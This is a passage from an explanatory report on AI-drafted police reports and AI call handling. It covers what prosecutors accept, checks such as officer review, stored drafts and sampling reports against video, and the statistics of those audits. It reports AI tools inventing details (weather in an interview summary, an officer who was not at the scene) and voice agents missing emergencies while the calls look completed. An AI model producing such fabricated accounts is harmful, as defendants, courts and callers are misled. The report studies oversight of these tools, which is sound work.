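The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A separate duty to tell people they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, still applies from August 2026. This duty covers systems that the public can use to report crimes.

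### What prosecutors accept

Prosecutors can act faster than legislatures, because police reports are of little use in a criminal case if the prosecutor won't accept them. In September 2024, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, was the first in the country to announce publicly that it would not accept AI-generated reports, according to Green.

FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* reproduces the office's memo. One objection was that most AI products don't meet the FBI's security rules. Draft One did meet them, in the office's view, but it kept no draft, did not track its error rate and automatically marked parts of the audio as unintelligible. Officers would therefore certify small errors without noticing them. If an officer later blamed the software in court, there would be nothing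 to confirm it.

Some of these reasons have weakened since 2024. Departments can now store the first draft, so an officer could show where an error came from. But Axon has still not published an error rate, and storing a draft doesn't help the officer notice a small mistake before signing. A prosecutor could set conditions based on the memo's objections, for example by accepting AI-drafted reports only from departments that keep drafts and check a sample against the video.

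The refusal is also hard to enforce, because experienced supervisors in the blinded Manchester study could not tell AI reports from ordinary ones. And it covers only criminal cases. Seattle's police watchdog looked into an employee accused of using AI to write emails and a type of report associated with the use of force, and found in April 2025 that the prosecutors' statement did not apply. The police department's manual gave no guidance on AI. The watchdog recommended that the department write a policy and require employees to disclose AI use in any report.

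Connecticut's chief state's attorney, Patrick Griffin, imposed a statewide moratorium on AI-written criminal reports in 2026 while agencies test the software and agree on rules. He told the Hartford Courant that officers would be "essentially swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard". The police chiefs' association supported him. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that the moratorium overtook a bill from the state's public defenders. The bill would have required agencies to retain every draft, not only the first, and officers to attest to every page.

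Griffin's objection is strong against tools that work from camera audio but weaker against software that tidies an officer's dictated account, because the officer is then swearing to his own words. Ryan Maynard, a state police captain, defended Draft One to the Courant, saying it draws only on the recording and so is "not going to fill in gaps". But Hertfordshire's tool also had a source to work from, an interview, and it still made up details about the weather.

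The moratorium had little effect on Connecticut's police, since the chiefs' association believed that fewer than five departments had explored the software. A ban would meet more resistance in a state where hundreds of officers already relied on it.

A small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI for reports, and Wayne County's prosecutor has warned police to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). Wayne County includes Detroit, so even an informal warning there affects many cases.

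Other offices accept the reports on conditions. Fortune reported in 2024 that prosecutors in Oklahoma City had advised caution in high-stakes cases, and that the police were using Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest. That restriction limits the damage a bad report can do. Grigg reported that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona sent police wording for a disclosure, which tells the court that AI was involved. Neither condition requires anyone to check whether the reports are accurate.

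### Different tasks need different checks

A single rule for all police AI would be too strict for some tasks and too weak for others. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks that language models could perform for police in England and Wales, and 17 risks. It illustrates the risks with 42 examples of how a case might wrongly proceed or wrongly stop. The examples come from legal and technical analysis rather than counts of real failures, so they help in choosing a check but not in estimating how often it will be needed.

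Looking up policy is the easiest of these tasks to control. The software searches a store of approved documents for passages relevant to an officer's question, and the model answers from them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Humberside's assistant, Cecil, also answers from approved documents. The main risk Calder and colleagues describe is an outdated store. An officer who follows a superseded rule could breach the codes of practice on police powers, and in a serious case a court might halt the prosecution. Officers can't tell that a rule is outdated by reading the answer carefully, so the force needs someone to update the documents, and each answer should link to a dated passage that the officer can open.

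An officer usually can't judge the accuracy of an AI translation. The model may misread dialect or slang, or replace an insult with something milder. If the offence depends on the exact words, the milder version could cause a sound case to fail. A signature from an officer who doesn't speak the language gives almost no assurance that the translation is accurate. The useful controls are keeping the original recording and having a qualified interpreter check any passage the case relies on.

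The officer drafting a witness statement should check the output, and so should the witness, because she knows whether the words are hers. Calder and colleagues warn that a false detail can cause trouble even if someone corrects it before she signs, because the earlier version should go on the list of unused material that prosecutors prepare for the defence. A barrister could then suggest that she had changed her story. Many rounds of editing might also look like police influence. The force should therefore keep the recording and the first draft, and record who made each change and why.

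Officers at the same incident tend to write their statements in similar, formulaic language. Another risk is that a model could make these statements nearly identical, which would let the defence suggest that the officers had colluded. Nobody reviewing one statement at a time would notice, so a supervisor has to read them side by side.

Omissions can also matter less in some tasks than in others. If software searches weeks of video for a person on a bicycle and misses some frames, the police may still be better off than if nobody had time to search. Tolerating omissions in a witness statement would not make sense, because an officer could have written it without the tool.

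### Which failures each check would catch

The table compares the checks that laws, prosecutors and vendors rely on.

| Check | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officer review | Errors about things the officer remembers clearly | Small, plausible errors and omissions |
| Supervisor approval | Contradictions, missing grounds for an arrest, absurd sentences | False details that fit the story |
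| Disclosure label | Nothing directly; alerts lawyers and judges | Every error, unless someone then investigates |
| Kept AI draft | What the officer changed or left alone | Errors in both versions, unless someone checks the recording |
| Limits by offence | Nothing; keeps the tool out of serious cases | Errors in minor cases |
| Forced edits | Gaps the software has flagged | Gaps it hasn't flagged |
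| Planted errors | Officers who don't read the draft | Officers who only skim it |
| Sampling against video | Misquotations, wrong speakers, unsupported claims about visible events | Smells, thoughts and anything off camera |
| Human takeover of calls | Emergencies the software recognises, and callers who ask for a person | Emergencies it doesn't recognise |

Officer review comes first because the officer is the only person in the process who was at the scene. But the officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise missed a false statement about a knife, and the King County report reached prosecutors even though it included an officer who was not at the scene. Careful review also takes time, as the EFF reported from Anchorage. A department that budgets for officers to finish reports in half the time is in effect assuming that they will review them quickly. If officers recorded their own accounts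 before seeing the draft, they would have something to check it against.

A sergeant reviewing a report can spot contradictions or a missing reason for an arrest, but she can't catch a misquotation unless she plays the recording.

Disclosure labels take little effort to add and are useful to people outside the department. California's fixed sentence is more practical than Utah's free wording because a public defender's office could search thousands of reports for it. But the sentence states only that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". The judge in the Phoenix drink-driving case wanted to know which factual claims the AI had written, and he could not have learned that from California's label.

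Labels also work only if officers and administrators leave them in place. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson cites an investigation that found police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, had turned off the default disclosures. Officers elsewhere pasted AI text into reports they presented as their own.

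Storing drafts works as a check only if someone compares them with the signed reports, and software can do part of that comparison automatically. If an officer's reports are nearly always identical to the drafts, the sergeant has a reason to watch a few of the videos. The officer may be careless, or may narrate so well on camera that the drafts need little correction. Nobody has published evidence on how well this method would identify officers who review their drafts poorly.

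A department that confines AI to misdemeanour reports is using it where an error does less harm but is also less likely to come to light. Ferguson points out that minor offences make up most of the criminal caseload, and that with so many plea bargains, a misdemeanour report may never face a real challenge. New Haven's police were testing Draft One only on low-priority calls without an arrest. Excluding all arrests avoids most of this problem, although a minor incident can become important later. For example, a report of a quarrel between neighbours may become evidence of motive if one of them is killed.

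The edits that report-writing software requires mostly prove that the officer changed the text. Axios (2025), reporting on three Minnesota cities that pay for Draft One, describes its bracketed blanks as a safeguard meant to make each report the officer's own. But an officer who deletes a blank instead of filling it in leaves out a fact that the software had correctly flagged as missing.

Planted errors would reveal more if they were plausible. A department could add "the driver slurred his words" to a draft and record whether the officer removed it. This would test his checking far better than an absurd error, such as a sentence about a squirrel spy network. Doing this in a live case would be reckless. Even if the software later deleted the sentence, the officer would have read a false detail about an incident he may have to testify about, and the memory experiments suggest that he might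 come to believe it. Using closed cases in training avoids that risk.

### When a person takes over a call

On emergency lines, the equivalent of officer review is a rule for when to hand the caller to a person. The best design transfers the caller to a person whenever there is doubt. New Orleans's crash tool does this by returning the caller to the queue after any response except a clear "yes". A voice agent that transfers callers only when it detects danger keeps them by default, and a call in which it misses danger looks like an ordinary completed call.

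A centre can find those failures only by listening to calls that the agent finished alone. The associations' 2% guideline would not find many. At San Diego's volume of nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls a year, 2% is 8,000 calls. With the invented rates used earlier, in which 0.5% of calls hide an emergency and the agent misses 2% of those, the expected number of misses in the sample is:

8,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.8

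At two minutes a call, reviewers would need about 270 hours to find roughly one missed emergency. They could find more in the same time by concentrating on calls that are more likely to be missed emergencies, such as those where the same number rings 911 again within the hour. A targeted search can't give an error rate, so a centre that wants one also needs a random sample.

### What 300 correct reports would show

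Sampling against video is the only check in the table that can tell a department how often its signed reports are wrong. Suppose it draws 300 AI-drafted reports at random, compares each with the recording and finds no material error, meaning one that could affect a decision about an arrest, a charge or a plea. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 reports is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

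(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If reviewers find no material errors in a sample, dividing 3 by the number of reports gives an approximate upper bound on the error rate, which is 1% for 300 reports. The true rate may be lower, but a rate above 1% would probably have produced at least one error in the sample. A department that files 10,000 AI-drafted reports a year could still have up to about 100 with a material error. If the reviewers found one error in the 300, the upper bound would rise to 1.6%, and with three it would be 2.6%.

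The calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the bound for a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.2%. The result also covers only what the camera could record. The department itself has to choose the reports at random after officers have signed them, because officers who knew which reports were in the sample would check those more carefully.

At 40 minutes of video per report and $60 per hour of staff time, the costs are:

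| Reports checked | Hours of video | Staff cost | 95% upper bound if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | $2,400 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 100 | $6,000 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 200 | $12,000 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 400 | $24,000 | 0.5% |

Draft One would have cost the Grover Beach police department $18,720 a year for its 24 officers, at the quoted price of $65 per officer per month. Checking 300 reports would add almost two thirds to that cost.

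Audits are hardest on small departments, which must check almost as many reports as large ones to reach the same level of certainty, unless the sample would cover a large share of all their reports. The Manchester trial's results are consistent with a saving of at most about ten minutes per report. At that rate, a department filing 10,000 AI-drafted reports a year would save almost 1,700 hours, far more than the 200 needed for an audit. A department filing 600 would save only 100 hours, half of what its audit would take. Vendors have claimed savings of 80% to 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Savings that large would exceed the audit time even in the small department, but no controlled trial supports them.

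Much of the official advice also assumes a large organisation. Felix and colleagues recommend appointing an AI compliance lead, forming oversight committees, assessing each tool's impact and auditing vendors, but a committee of three officers would include a quarter of a 12-officer department.

Small departments could share the work. If ten of them used the same tool and settings and each checked 30 reports, each would spend about 20 hours. If they found no errors in the 300 reports, the upper bound on their average error rate would be 1%. A state agency or a prosecutor's office could draw the sample and train the reviewers. One department could still have a much higher error rate than the average, because finding no errors in 30 reports is compatible with a rate of almost 10%. It would make sense to check more reports from a department whose officers rarely change their drafts.
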